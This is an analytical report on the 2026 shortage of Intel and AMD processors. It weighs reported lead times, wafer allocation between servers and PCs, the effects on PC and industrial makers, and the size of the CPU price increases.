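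Intel had warned that supply shortages would reduce both PC and data-center revenue in the first quarter of 2026, with PC revenue falling more. PC revenue did fall another 6%, to $7.7 billion, but data-center revenue rose 7%, to $5.1 billion. Intel credited better supply than it had expected, price increases, and a shift toward higher-value products. It also sold chips it had earlier written down because it doubted anyone would buy them.

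Intel's server chip shipments in the first quarter of 2026 were roughly level with both the previous quarter and a year earlier, according to TweakTown's *AMD hits an all-time high x86 CPU market share record*. Its data-center revenue grew 22% over the same year, so most of that growth came from higher prices, more expensive models and other products, such as the custom chips Intel designs for customers. Holding level from the fourth quarter to the first is still better than usual, because server sales normally dip after the new year. Intel's total processor shipments fell by more than 10% year over year, so by March 2026 the drop in PC chips was much clearer than the gain in server chips.

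### AMD has to share TSMC's factories

To sell more server CPUs, AMD needs to get more wafers from TSMC or reallocate those it has already ordered. Either way, its CPUs compete with AI accelerators for wafers. Ryzen 9000 and the standard Turin share TSMC's 4 nm technology with Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. The dense version of Turin shares 3 nm with the compute dies of AMD's own MI350 accelerators. Venice and AMD's MI450 accelerators both need 2 nm wafers, and AMD planned to release both in the second half of 2026.

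Server CPUs and accelerators both need large substrates, packaging capacity and time on test machines, so more wafers alone would not be enough. In May 2026, AMD's Lisa Su said the company was working with its suppliers to increase both wafer supply and "back end" (packaging and testing) capacity.

AMD can choose between desktop PCs and servers later than Intel can, because Ryzen 9000 and standard Turin EPYC processors use the same chiplets and AMD can allocate them after the wafer is finished. A 128-core EPYC needs 16 of these eight-core chiplets, enough for 16 eight-core desktop processors. Server processors also need matching input/output dies and substrates, which limits how many chiplets AMD can move from desktops to servers. AMD's main laptop processors use a single die with built-in graphics, which cannot go into an EPYC.

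AMD has a financial reason to favor server CPUs. Its finance chief, Jean Hu, said in May that growth in server CPUs was raising the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. The MI450 accelerator would earn less than AMD's average margin. But AMD could not simply drop accelerators for CPUs, because it had promised large deliveries to OpenAI and Meta.

In public, AMD has talked about adding supply. On its February 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked how much more capacity AMD could get from TSMC and how long the wafers would take. Su gave no quantity or date, but said AMD had noticed demand rising over the previous couple of quarters, had already increased its supply of server CPUs, and could keep increasing it through 2026, according to AlphaStreet's transcript. She also said AMD had spent two years planning for a large increase in both CPUs and GPUs and was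 now signing supply agreements that ran for several more years.

Some of the evidence supports her. Mercury found that AMD's server shipments grew at more than three times the seasonal average in the fourth quarter, so AMD expanded faster than Intel without owning a fab. AMD forecast that its server CPU revenue would rise again in the first quarter, when it normally falls by a high single-digit percentage. AMD also told Reuters that it was confident of meeting demand worldwide, but the same story reported that AMD had warned customers in China of supply constraints. In May, AMD itself described the supply chain as tight.

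Reuters wrote that TSMC had prioritized AI chips, leaving limited capacity for CPUs. It gave no source, and AMD's statement in the story does not confirm the claim. The claim is plausible because accelerators were TSMC's most sought-after products, but it does not show how many wafers AMD requested and did not get.

The reports that AMD put servers ahead of PCs have weaker evidence behind them than the reports about Intel. In March 2026 Nikkei Asia reported that both companies were concentrating on server processors, according to heise online's *Processor shortage to become acute in the coming months*. Heise considered this obvious for AMD, which had so far shown only EPYC models from its next generation, but the order in which a company presents its products doesn't reliably show how it divides its wafers. Nikkei's most direct source was an unnamed executive at a gaming PC company, who said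 that Intel and AMD had "prioritized capacity for server CPUs", as quoted in PC Gamer's *CPU shortage is getting more serious day by day*. A buyer can only infer why it receives fewer chips than it ordered.

In May, an analyst told Su he assumed AMD was moving some of its silicon from PC chips to data centers. She neither confirmed nor denied this, and talked about demand, expensive laptops and the effect of memory prices.

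While Intel's PC business was shrinking, AMD's client revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 26% higher than a year earlier. It was 7% lower than in the fourth quarter of 2025, a fall that AMD called seasonal. Part of the year-over-year growth came from more expensive models, and AMD might have sold more PC chips if it had not needed the silicon for servers.

The executive quoted by Nikkei expected far fewer processors in the second quarter than in the first, while AMD forecast modest growth in its combined PC and gaming business for the same period. Both forecasts could be right if AMD gave more chips to large customers such as Dell, HP and Lenovo and fewer to small gaming brands. Those three companies were expanding their ranges of AMD business computers, and sales of PCs with AMD's business processors had risen by more than half in a year.

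## February to May 2026: PC makers report that processors are scarcer than memory

Buyers of server processors reported long waits before PC makers did. On 6 February 2026, Reuters reported that Intel had warned customers in China, which accounts for more than a fifth of its revenue, that some server CPUs would take up to six months to arrive. Two people with knowledge of the delays said Intel was rationing fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and had a large backlog of orders for them, according to RTÉ. A distributor said some AMD products took eight to ten weeks. In a statement to Reuters, Intel did not dispute the delays and repeated that supply would improve from the second quarter.

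The length of a wait suggests how far along in production the chips were. A buyer can get a processor within a week or two only if it is already in a warehouse. Partly finished wafers can fill an order in eight to twelve weeks. An order that needs new wafers takes the cycle time of about three months, plus some weeks for packaging and testing. Six months is longer than that entire process, so customers facing that wait were probably queuing behind older orders for wafers that Intel had not yet started.

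American buyers reported similar waits in March. Mike Turicchi of NCS Technologies, a Virginia company that resells PCs and builds rugged servers, said new orders for entry-level and midrange Xeons could take six months, according to CRN's *Intel Global Channel Chief On CPU Shortage*. Suppliers had also told his company that new orders for Intel-based Chromebooks, cheap laptops that run Google's ChromeOS, could take a year. But Greg King of D&H Distributing, a large wholesaler, had noticed Intel supply problems only with Chromebooks.

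Dave Guzzi, who runs Intel's worldwide sales through distributors and resellers, told CRN in February that customers "across the board", including cloud companies, were getting less than they wanted. He denied that Intel had given everything to one customer. His account is compatible with Tan's January comments about prioritizing hyperscalers' CPU orders, because some customers could still have been getting a larger share of what they wanted than others.

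By late March the shortage had also reached some of the most expensive server chips. Lenovo's head of data-center sales, Vlad Rozanovich, said the company was starting to run short of higher-end Xeon 6 processors used in GPU servers, according to CRN's *Lenovo Exec Sees AI Demand Straining High-End CPU Supply Amid Memory Crunch*. Lenovo had warned some customers that it might not be able to ship certain data-center products within six months. GPUs, network cards and memory were also scarce, so that warning is weak evidence of a processor shortage.

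### The shortage reaches PC makers

In late March, Nikkei Asia reported that the average lead time for a CPU had grown from one or two weeks to between eight and twelve, close to the waits for AMD chips that Reuters had reported from China. This average became the most widely repeated figure of the shortage, usually in articles about PCs. But the longer quotation in Tom's Hardware's *PC makers face shortages of Intel and AMD CPUs* shows that it came from an executive at a server manufacturer, so it is better evidence about server CPUs than about laptop chips. Another executive said that the longest waits were six months, which the article's headline nevertheless applies to PC makers.

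| Reported in | Who gave the figure | Product | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Two people with knowledge of the delays | 4th and 5th Gen Xeon in China | Up to six months |
| February | A distributor | Some AMD products in China | 8–10 weeks |
| March | NCS Technologies | Entry-level and midrange Xeon | Up to six months |
| March | Suppliers of NCS Technologies | Intel-based Chromebooks | Up to a year |
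| March | Executive at a server manufacturer | CPUs on average | 8–12 weeks, previously 1–2 |

Nikkei reported that HP, Dell and Asus had seen a growing gap since late February between the processors they needed and those they received, according to a summary by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper. Jose Liao, who manages Asus's systems business, told Nikkei that he expected midrange x86 chips to be the scarcest and that the gap was "indeed widening", as PC Gamer quotes him. The unnamed executive at a gaming PC company worried that his firm would not get more processors even if it paid more. He considered the CPU shortage "no less" serious than the memory shortage.

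The evidence of waits for processors comes from far fewer people than the number of articles suggests. TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Says CPU Supply Tightness Is Affecting All Customers* (2026) combines the CRN interviews with the Reuters story from China, and the DIGITIMES summary draws on Nikkei, so neither independently confirms the waits.

### The DIGITIMES report of 17 April

In March the gaming executive had feared that paying more would stop helping buyers get processors. Three weeks later, industry contacts told DIGITIMES that this had already happened. DIGITIMES's *CPU shortage more acute than memory; industry awaits Intel 18A yield improvement*, an English translation of a Chinese article, reported that buyers could still get limited quantities of memory at higher prices, but several Intel and AMD processors were effectively unavailable at any price. Both companies had recently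 raised prices, but people in the notebook supply chain expected no further increase soon, because they were struggling to get chips at all.

Raptor Lake, Intel's 2022 processor family, was the scarcest. One source told DIGITIMES that lead times for it had become meaningless because waiting did not guarantee delivery. A factory can plan around a twelve-week wait, but without a delivery date it cannot decide when to buy the screens, batteries and memory for the same machines.

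Low-end Intel chips had been in short supply since 2025, so some PC makers had switched to AMD. By April they were reporting shortages at both companies. However, DIGITIMES did not name any AMD models, and most of the details it gave were about Intel.

Analysts expected Intel to discontinue Raptor Lake during 2026 and PC makers to move to Arrow Lake or Panther Lake, with most choosing Arrow Lake because it was one generation old and cheaper. But Intel had apparently promised customers that it would make its older CPUs "abundantly available", according to a headline that NewMaxx (2026) shared on 8 April in *Raptor Lake chips 'not going anywhere'*. A headline is weak evidence, and even if Intel made the promise, its older CPUs were not abundantly available that month.

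Makers of industrial PCs were among the hardest hit. Industrial PCs are sturdy computers that run factory machines, medical equipment or ticket gates. DIGITIMES put Intel's share of this market at roughly 90%, so few of these companies had AMD designs ready. Their customers also tend to keep one design for many years and may have to recertify a machine if its processor changes.

The report's sources linked relief to better yields on Intel 18A, but the link is indirect. Intel makes Raptor Lake chips on Intel 7, so better 18A yields cannot increase their supply. Better yields help only if PC makers redesign their laptops for 18A processors and stop ordering the older ones. They help even less for industrial PC makers that have to keep an old design in production.

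DIGITIMES also reported Tan as saying that 18A production had begun but yields were still below expectations. On 23 April, six days later, Tan told investors that 18A yields were ahead of Intel's internal projections. The two statements may not conflict, because yields can beat Intel's projections and still be lower than it would like. Zinsner had said in October 2025 that 18A yields were good enough for supply but too low for healthy profits, according to *Intel tells PC makers to adopt 18A CPUs or lose their supply* in Tom's Hardware. If so, poor 18A yields were reducing Intel's profits more than they were limiting the supply of processors to PC makers.

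Later articles added explanations that the DIGITIMES article does not contain. Overclock3D's *Industry faces "acute" CPU shortage with hope that Intel 18A yields improve* linked the shortage to sales of large Xeons, which made Intel's other CPUs scarce. Longport's *Global CPU Shortage Hits* gave a shift of foundry production towards AI chips as the root cause and added examples of shop prices above list price. The experts in the DIGITIMES article said AI demand was straining the supply of GPUs, substrates, memory, small electronic components and CPUs all at once, and they described an industry-wide transition rather than one company's strategy. Overclock3D's explanation is closer to what Intel had told investors about moving wafers to servers.

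PC Gamer's *Report claims the global CPU shortage is 'more acute for processors'* described the industrial PC makers as makers of "enterprise-level machines", which readers could easily take to mean office PCs or servers. The estimate that Intel holds 90% of the market applies only to industrial computers. Intel's share of x86 processors for PCs and servers was about 70% in the first quarter, according to Mercury Research figures published by HotHardware.

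### Why a missing processor stops a computer

The number of computers that a factory can build depends on its scarcest part. If it has C processors and M gigabytes of memory, and puts m gigabytes into each machine, it can build

N = min(C, M/m)

A PC maker can put less memory in each laptop, but every laptop needs a processor. Suppose a company has orders for 1,000 laptops with 16 GB of memory each. If only half the memory arrives, it can still ship all 1,000 laptops with 8 GB each. If only half the processors arrive, it can ship 500 laptops, and the parts for the other 500 stay in the warehouse.

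A manager at a PC maker also told Nikkei in May that his company could reduce the amount and specification of memory, but "we can't ship a notebook or computer without a CPU", as heise online quotes him. Liu had already reported in *PC chipmakers warn CPU shortages cloud 2026 shipment outlook* that makers of the smaller chips around a PC's processor saw the CPU shortage as a new threat to their 2026 shipments.

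A PC maker can only reduce the memory in each laptop so far. If the company in the example had a quarter of the memory it had planned for, each laptop would get 4 GB, which is the minimum for Windows 11 and too little for comfortable use. Microsoft also requires at least 16 GB for a PC to carry its Copilot+ label, so for expensive laptops, memory can be almost as hard a limit as the processor.

A PC maker can substitute memory chips more easily than processors. Several companies make memory chips to common standards, so one supplier's chips can often replace another's after some testing. A laptop's processor is usually soldered to a circuit board designed for that processor family, so a factory with thousands of those boards may be unable to use a chip from another family, even a faster one.

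The two markets also responded differently to shortages. Memory prices rose until some buyers dropped out, and companies willing to pay could still get some. Intel and AMD raised prices much less and rationed their chips, so the processor shortage showed up mainly as missing deliveries. Guzzi had told CRN in February that any CPU price changes would be relatively small and "nothing like" those in memory.

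DIGITIMES compared processors and memory by whether a buyer could get the part at all. That measure makes sense for a factory with a stopped production line, but it does not establish that processor output fell further short of demand than memory output did, because DIGITIMES had no figure for either shortfall. If Intel had doubled the price of Raptor Lake, many buyers would have given up, and those who remained might have called it expensive but available.

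Some named sources in the industry thought memory was the greater problem. King at D&H said so in March, citing schools that were ordering Chromebooks a month or two early to avoid price increases. In Bouchard and Ngatia (2026), *PC Market Enters Volatile Year with Confidence*, the market research firm IDC expected the PC makers with the most secure access to memory to do best that year, and did not mention processors. Both views predate the DIGITIMES report and concern sales over the whole year, which depend as much on price as on whether a factory can finish its machines in a given month.

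### An order for 100 processors

In May, Nikkei gave the most concrete account of the shortage. An executive at a PC maker said that his company had ordered 100 Intel 7 processors and received only 20, plus ten 18A chips that it had not asked for. Intel had told the company that if it refused the 18A chips, other PC makers would get them.

PC Gamer's *Intel is reportedly forcing PC builders to buy its latest, most expensive* has a fuller quotation, in which the executive calls this an "additional order". Several retellings omit the word "additional". The company was asking for more than it had already arranged to buy, so its total supply of Intel 7 chips had not necessarily fallen by 80%. The round numbers are probably proportions rather than actual quantities, since PC makers normally buy far more than 100 processors at a time.

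Even the proportion of orders filled can exaggerate the shortage. A company that needs 30 processors and expects to receive three in every ten it orders has a reason to order 100, especially if it can cancel without penalty. The anecdote is better evidence of how Intel was dividing its output than of the size of the shortage.

Other sources described the same policy to Nikkei. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel had effectively stopped giving consumer PC makers additional Intel 7 chips and told them that its 18A processors were in better supply than Alder Lake (the family before Raptor Lake), Raptor Lake or Arrow Lake. This undercut the plan analysts had described to DIGITIMES a month earlier, for PC makers to move mainly to Arrow Lake. Intel told Nikkei that its new Core Series 3 chips were "integral" to its PC strategy, but did not confirm that it was pushing customers towards 18A.

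PC makers had considered 18A chips too expensive for most buyers and had designed only a few laptops around them, partly as a favor to Intel. Now they needed more of these models to keep their supply of processors. One executive said a new design would take at least three months to complete and test. A laptop with an expensive processor also needs a better screen and other better parts to justify its price, so the shortage of cheap chips was pushing manufacturers to make more expensive computers.

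In June, people at three of the six largest laptop brands told the journalist Tim Culpan that the 18A chips were also in tight supply, according to PC Gamer's *New report claims Intel is struggling to supply laptop CPUs*.

### Shop shelves and shipment figures

The shortage was hard to see among gaming processors that spring. In April, PC Gamer found many gaming CPUs still on sale at reasonable prices. When PC Gamer covered Nikkei's report in May, the American online shop Newegg had Intel's new Core Ultra 7 270K Plus in stock. This desktop chip belongs to the Arrow Lake generation, whose supply Intel had just described to PC makers as tight.

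The availability of these chips disproves the broadest reading of the reports, that nobody could buy Intel or AMD processors, but it is weaker evidence against the specific claims. Shops sell boxed desktop processors, while most laptop processors come soldered to a board and are not sold on their own. TSMC makes the main computing silicon in the 270K Plus, so that chip does not compete with Raptor Lake for Intel 7 wafers. Even if a retailer had a few hundred of the right chips, they would not be enough to keep a laptop factory running.

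PC shipments seem to be stronger evidence against a severe shortage. Bouchard and Ngatia counted 65.6 million PCs shipped in the first quarter of 2026, 2.5% more than a year earlier. Gartner (2026) put the growth at 4%. TechInsights' *Commercial Refresh and Cost Pressures Shape Notebook PC Market in Q1 2026* (2026) reported that notebook shipments rose 5%. DIGITIMES itself wrote that ODMs had shipped more notebooks than expected because the brands were taking deliveries early.

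Much of this growth came from PC makers and distributors stocking up before expected price rises, and Gartner saw no "genuine demand" behind the increase, according to BizTechReports' *Gartner Says Worldwide PC Shipments Increased 4% in First Quarter of 2026* (2026). Companies that build PCs early also use up their processors sooner.

Although PC shipments rose, client CPU shipments fell 8.6% from a year earlier, according to *First-quarter client CPU shipments decreased -15% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026). PC makers could ship more computers with fewer new processors by using chips they had bought in 2025, when CPU shipments were unusually high. Apple, which designs its own processors, also accounted for some of the growth in PC shipments. Without Apple, IDC's figures show an increase of about 1.9%. Computers that left factories in February or March contained processors delivered weeks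 or months earlier, so the first-quarter figures don't reliably show whether factories could get processors in April.

Peddie instead blamed the fall in processor shipments on expensive memory, the effects of the war in Iran, and the end of the early buying that had raised sales in 2025. He did not mention a shortage. Mercury Research pointed to supply constraints at Intel, whose total shipments fell over the year while AMD's rose by nearly 17%. HotHardware quotes Mercury as calling the effect of those constraints "far more obvious" in this comparison. Weak demand alone should have hurt both companies, but the comparison is imperfect because the totals include servers and game consoles, and AMD had been gaining customers for years.

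Techzine's *AMD gains ground in servers thanks to AI boom* reports that AMD's share of x86 laptop processors rose from 22.5% to 28.3% in a year, and that Mercury cited the limited supply of Intel chips as an important reason. In desktops, Intel's share recovered from 63.6% in the fourth quarter to 66.8% in the first. The shortage was therefore probably worse in laptops, which is consistent with shelves being full of desktop processors.

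In April, Intel reported that its factories had produced more in the first quarter than its own cautious forecast, but demand still exceeded supply. The extra output was not spread evenly across products. Revenue from Intel's newer chips for AI PCs grew 8% from the previous quarter, and these chips made up more than 60% of its client CPUs. If that share refers to revenue, sales of all other client products fell by roughly a fifth in three months. Part of that drop was seasonal, but it also fits PC makers' complaints if Intel was making more new chips and fewer old ones.

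The main weakness of the claim that some processors were unavailable at any price is that its sources were anonymous. DIGITIMES named none of its industry contacts, and the gaming executive and the buyer of 100 processors were also anonymous. They had good reason to withhold their names, since Intel was deciding how many chips each of them would get. PC makers also had a reason to publicize the shortage, because it helped them justify higher prices. Named sources, including Guzzi, Turicchi, Liao and Rozanovich, confirmed that processors were scarce, but none of them said that any were unavailable at any price.

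The claim is believable for Raptor Lake and some cheap laptop chips, because anonymous accounts, Intel's sales figures and the limits of its Intel 7 factories all support it. The evidence that some AMD models were completely unavailable is much weaker.

### Industrial PC makers kept growing

The shortage is better documented for industrial PC makers than for most buyers because several of them are publicly listed. In March, the Taiwanese company DFI warned that CPUs and memory would both be in short supply in the first half of the year, according to Tu's *DFI posts 15% revenue growth in 2025*. By May, DFI still had plenty of orders, but longer waits for parts had become the main limit on its revenue, according to DIGITIMES's *DFI flags supply crunch, not orders, as 2026's real growth ceiling*.

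Advantech, the largest company in the field, nevertheless grew quickly. Advantech (2026) reported first-quarter revenue 17% higher than a year earlier. Over the first half, revenue in US dollars rose 33.2%, according to Advantech's *1H & 2Q 2026 Investor Conference Call Transcript (Summary)* (2026). Price increases contributed 12.8 percentage points of that, and larger shipments and a more valuable mix of products contributed the other 20.4. Intel has a 90% share of this market, so Advantech could not have grown this much unless only certain Intel CPUs were unavailable or it was using chips it had bought earlier.

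In May, Nikkei's sources gave a different account of industrial supply from DIGITIMES's. According to heise online, Intel preferred to sell its remaining Raptor Lake chips to industrial PC makers, who paid more, and their supply had reportedly improved. One executive at a consumer PC maker said Intel's margin was about 20% higher on industrial chips. Intel may have moved chips to industrial customers after the worst weeks of April, or consumer PC makers may have assumed that industrial PC makers were better supplied.

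Even if supply improved, the shortage continued. In August, Advantech's finance chief, Eric Chen, still listed Intel CPUs among the parts in short supply, along with circuit boards and some power chips, while solid-state drives and DDR4, an older type of memory, had become easier to get. His statement is the best support from a named source for the DIGITIMES comparison, but it concerns one company, came four months later, and covers older memory that matters more to industrial PCs than to new laptops.

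### How buyers coped

Large brands generally did better than small ones. In the first quarter, shipments grew 8.6% at Lenovo, 7.7% at Dell and 17.1% at Asus, while the combined shipments of companies outside IDC's top five fell 6.2%. Dell and Asus grew even though both had noticed a widening CPU shortage since late February. HP was just as large a customer, but its shipments fell 4.9%. Large companies also had better access to memory, so the shipment figures don't show how much of their advantage came from a better allocation of processors.

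AMD's larger share of laptop chips suggests that many companies switched to it, though they could not do so quickly. Erik Stromquist, chairman of the Chromebook maker CTL, told CRN that a manufacturer that had planned its 2026 models around Intel could hardly change "on the fly". Rozanovich said that more server customers were asking about AMD, but that AMD was not "immune" to the shortage either.

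When the newest Xeons were scarce, some server buyers considered going back to Emerald Rapids or even Cascade Lake, the second-generation Xeon Scalable line, which Intel had already discontinued and would stop shipping by October, according to CRN's *Intel Exec Confirms CPU Price Increases For OEMs Amid Supply Crunch*. Emerald Rapids was a poor alternative because Intel was already rationing it in China and makes it on Intel 7, the same process as Raptor Lake. Cascade Lake uses an older process, so it doesn't compete with Raptor Lake for capacity, but it uses more electricity for the same work.

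Others kept the newer products and changed the configuration. Lenovo suggested alternatives that were slower or used more power, and customers in a hurry sometimes paid more for quick delivery. Lenovo also promised to ship a range of ready-made data-center products within ten days, with prices valid for 30 days. Chris Bogan of Mark III Systems, a Texas company that builds systems with Lenovo equipment, told CRN that it could usually get what it wanted, and that most customers could change a configuration without harming their project. The longest lead times often applied to one particular chip, so they were not typical of every order.

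PC makers had less freedom, because a new laptop design takes months. Asus co-chief executive S.Y. Hsu confirmed on an earnings call that the company gave priority to its more expensive models. When processors and memory are both scarce, a PC maker earns more by putting its limited supply of processors into expensive machines. This left fewer cheap laptops for buyers who could not pay more.

Chromebook makers turned to Arm processors from the Taiwanese company MediaTek. King said many of D&H's customers were looking at these machines in March. *處理器價格持續暴漲原因找到了!*, an article on the Taiwanese financial site cnyes, forecast that MediaTek's shipments of Chromebook processors would grow by more than 40% in 2026, even as the shortage reduced total Chromebook shipments to 18 million. Schools could switch fairly easily because ChromeOS runs mostly web and Android apps, which work on both Arm and x86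 chips.

Qualcomm was the main supplier of Arm processors for Windows laptops. PC makers were willing to use more of its Snapdragon processors if it could deliver more than Intel and AMD, according to heise online. Some older Windows programs and hardware drivers don't work on Arm, so Snapdragon laptops were a harder choice for companies with specialized software. Arm chips had 14.4% of the PC market in the first quarter, according to Mercury figures reported by Techzine, but that is weak evidence of a move away from Intel. Apple alone had 9.5% of PC shipments, according to IDC, so most of those Arm chips were probably in Macs.

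Industrial companies also spread their risk. Advantech was adding designs with AMD processors and with Arm chips from Qualcomm and the Chinese company Rockchip. It also began ordering its most important parts 12 to 18 months ahead, instead of six to eight. This gave Advantech a better place in the queue, but such early orders are partly guesses. When many companies do the same, suppliers receive orders for parts for computers that no customer has yet ordered.

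## March to September 2026: how far prices rose

PC makers that did get processors paid more for them, but estimates of the increase vary widely. In April 2026, ODMs told Commercial Times, a Taiwanese financial newspaper, that prices had risen 5–10% for consumer CPUs and 10–20% for server CPUs since March. TrendForce's *Server CPU Prices Up as Much as 20% Since March* (2026) repeated those figures on 22 April. The article appeared on TrendForce News, which collects reports from other outlets and operates separately from TrendForce's research team, so the figures come from some buyers and not from TrendForce's analysts.

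### Who gave which figure

PC processor prices had hardly risen by early February. Several PC sellers in Huaqiangbei, a huge electronics market in Shenzhen, told the Chinese news agency Cailian Press that they saw no clear sign of an increase, according to TrendForce's *CPU Prices Reportedly Diverge as Consumer Stays Flat* (2026). Distributors still had stock, and competition made it hard for chipmakers to pass on their costs. Some traders had even cut back on CPUs to sell memory, which earned them more.

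Cailian's industry sources said that Intel and AMD had sold most of their 2026 server CPU capacity and planned to raise prices by 10–15%. According to TrendForce's later summary, Reuters reported the same week that Intel's server processors in China cost on average over 10% more, though the increase varied by contract.

On 10 March, TrendForce's *Rising Memory and CPU Prices Could Push Mainstream Notebook Prices Up* (2026) reported that Intel had already raised prices for some entry-level and older notebook CPUs by more than 15% and planned to raise prices for its mainstream and more expensive ones in the second quarter. On 19 March, Korea's ET News reported that Intel had told its major customers of a 10% increase. Accounts of that report differ on which chips were affected. Tom's Guide's *'Difficult to survive': RAMaggedon hits Intel* says the increase applies to most of Intel's CPUs, while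 Tech4Gamers' *Intel Announces 10% Price Increase For It's Consumer CPUs* (2026) says it applies to all of its consumer CPUs.

Nikkei Asia then reported that average CPU prices had risen 10–15% and that both Intel and AMD had told customers of increases in March and April (Yang, 2026, *Intel confirms CPU price rises amid supply constraints, raising global hardware costs*). The same week, Intel's David Feng, who manages its PC segments, confirmed to CRN that the company had raised prices for OEMs, partly because of supply constraints. His statement does not establish how much Intel's contract prices rose. The evidence for AMD is weaker because it comes only from unnamed customers and industry sources.

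| Reported in 2026 | Who gave the figure | Prices covered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February | PC sellers in Shenzhen, to Cailian Press | Consumer CPUs | Mostly flat |
| 4 February | Industry sources, to Cailian Press | Server CPUs (planned increase) | 10–15% |
| February | Reuters | Intel server CPUs in China | Over 10% on average |
| 10 March | TrendForce's analysts | Some entry-level and older Intel notebook CPUs | Over 15% |
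| 19 March | ET News | Most Intel CPUs, or all its consumer CPUs | 10% |
| Late March | Nikkei Asia | CPUs on average | 10–15% |
| Late March | David Feng of Intel, to CRN | Intel CPUs for OEMs | Increase confirmed |
| 22 April | ODMs, to Commercial Times | Consumer CPUs since March | 5–10% |
| 22 April | ODMs, to Commercial Times | Server CPUs since March | 10–20% |

In April, an unnamed Chinese research firm gave a much higher estimate. It expected Intel to raise prices again in May, to about 30% above their 2025 level, according to Tech4Gamers' *Intel Is Reportedly Increasing CPU Prices Again In May* (2026). Later reports do not support a separate increase in May. In September, journalists listing Intel's earlier increases named one in the first quarter and one in July.

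### Why the figures can all be right

Most of these figures are for contract prices, so two PC makers can face different increases for the same chip. TrendForce's analysts expected the largest brands to get better terms than small ones. In late April, Willetts (2026), in *Intel and AMD CPU prices are increasing by up to 20%*, found that the reported increases had not yet reached shop prices. AMD's popular Ryzen 7 9800X3D was cheaper in Britain than it had ever been.

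How much a company's CPU costs rise also depends on which chips it buys. If Intel raised its cheap chips by 15% and its expensive ones by 5%, a company that spends 70% of its CPU budget on cheap chips would pay 12% more, while one that spends 30% on them would pay 8% more. The two companies could therefore report different increases in CPU prices, and both would be accurate.

The starting date can change the result just as much. If a chip cost $100 in December, $115 in early March and $121 in April, its price has risen 21% since December but only about 5% since March. The ODMs counted from March, so their 5–10% may leave out the increase of more than 15% that TrendForce's analysts had already noticed in cheap notebook chips. The two figures therefore do not contradict each other.

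### The April forecasts, compounded

Commercial Times also published forecasts. Its sources said that Intel had raised PC prices in March and server prices on 1 April, and the market expected another 8–10% in the second half of the year. If a server CPU had already gone up by 10–20%, the two increases together would be

1.10 × 1.08 ≈ 1.19 and 1.20 × 1.10 = 1.32

or 19–32%. For consumer CPUs, the same calculation gives 13–21%. Both ranges assume that the second increase would apply equally to PC and server chips, which the forecast did not specify.

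The sources expected AMD to raise server prices twice, in the second and third quarters, by a total of 16–17%. Two equal increases would each be about 8% (1.08 × 1.08 ≈ 1.17), which is about the same as the 8–10% expected from Intel in a single round. Willetts concluded that AMD planned the larger increase, but that conclusion compares AMD's total for two rounds with Intel's figure for one.

### Intel's list prices in July

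In early July, journalists noticed that Intel had raised the recommended prices of three desktop processors launched in March. *Intel Cites Rising Supply Chain Costs As The Reason For Raising Prices* (Khan, 2026) reports that Intel confirmed the change to the German site Hardwareluxx. Intel also confirmed higher prices for some server CPUs. *Intel confirms price hikes on select consumer and server CPUs*, from Tom's Hardware, compares the new list prices with the old ones. The table shows prices for the three desktop chips and a selection of the Xeon server chips, using the upper figure where Intel recommends a range.

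| Processor | Launch price | Price before | New price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Ultra 7 270K Plus | $299 | $299 | $349 | 17% |
| Core Ultra 5 250K Plus | $199 | $199 | $229 | 15% |
| Core Ultra 5 250KF Plus | $184 | $184 | $214 | 16% |
| Xeon 6980P (128 cores) | $17,800 | $12,460 | $13,955 | 12% |
| Xeon 6972P (96 cores) | $11,805 | $10,220 | $11,446 | 12% |
| Xeon 6952P (96 cores) | $11,400 | $9,115 | $10,209 | 12% |
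| Xeon Platinum 8592+ (64 cores) | $11,600 | $11,600 | $12,992 | 12% |

These are the best-documented price increases of the year because they apply to named models and Intel confirmed them. Intel did not raise prices on the older desktop chips in the same Arrow Lake family, including the flagship Core Ultra 9 285K, which stayed at $599.

The Xeon 6980P was still 22% cheaper than at launch, because Intel had cut its list price sharply in early 2025 to compete with AMD. Some shops then sold it for well below the reduced price, according to heise online's *Intel sells top server model with 128 cores at half price*. Tom's Hardware points out that the new list prices can be double what shops charged in mid-2025, but those shop prices were discounted, so the comparison does not mean that Intel doubled its list prices.

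The Xeon Platinum 8592+ now costs more than it did at launch, which is unusual for a processor from 2023. It is part of the Emerald Rapids generation, which competes with Raptor Lake PC chips for Intel 7 wafers. A wafer with room for 34 of these processors would bring in about $47,000 more at the new list price, before accounting for defects. This slightly strengthens the case for using the wafer for server chips.

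The articles do not give the day on which the Xeon prices changed. The 12% could be a new increase or the April increase that Commercial Times had reported, which journalists noticed only in July, so adding up all the published percentages may count one increase twice. If the two increases were separate, a buyer whose price had risen 10–20% by April and then followed the list price would pay 23–34% more than in March. If they were the same, that buyer would pay only 10–20% more.

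*Intel Hikes CPU Prices, Adding to PC Industry's Cost Pressures* (Li and Liu, 2026) reports that after the July increases, several institutions still expected prices to rise another 8–10% in the second half of the year. In April, the market had expected the same increase, so this may be the old forecast repeated rather than a new one on top of the July prices.

Intel's new recommended prices for the 270K Plus and 250K Plus were partly catching up with what shops already charged. Greenbaum (2026), in *Intel Just Made PC Gaming Even More Expensive*, found that Amazon sold the 270K Plus for $309.99 and the 250K Plus for $219.99 in early July. Both prices had been roughly the same for several weeks, and both were above Intel's old recommended price but below the top of its new range.

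### Chinese server buyers commit to volumes without a fixed price

The largest price increase in any of the reports was in China. On 23 July, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Intel and AMD were signing longer purchase commitments with Chinese server customers. One of them said that prices for some CPUs had risen by more than 40% since January, and that some were still rising by over 10% a month (The Star, *Intel, AMD sign server CPU deals with Chinese firms*, 2026).

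The 40% figure comes from one anonymous person and applies to some products, so it is not an average for China or the world. Over the nearly seven months since the start of the year, it equals about 5% a month. A rise of 10% every month would have made a product almost 90% more expensive, so the steepest monthly increases must have been recent or have involved other products.

A contract price can rise by 40% even though the list price rises by only 12%. If L is the list price and d the buyer's discount, the buyer pays

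P = L(1 − d)

Suppose a cloud company bought the Xeon 6980P at half its old list price, for $6,230. Intel then raises the list price by 12% and cuts the discount to 37.5%. The company pays about $8,720, or 40% more. In this example, most of the increase comes from the smaller discount, which nobody outside the negotiation can see. The source did not say where in the supply chain prices had risen so much, so Chinese resellers may also have added a markup.

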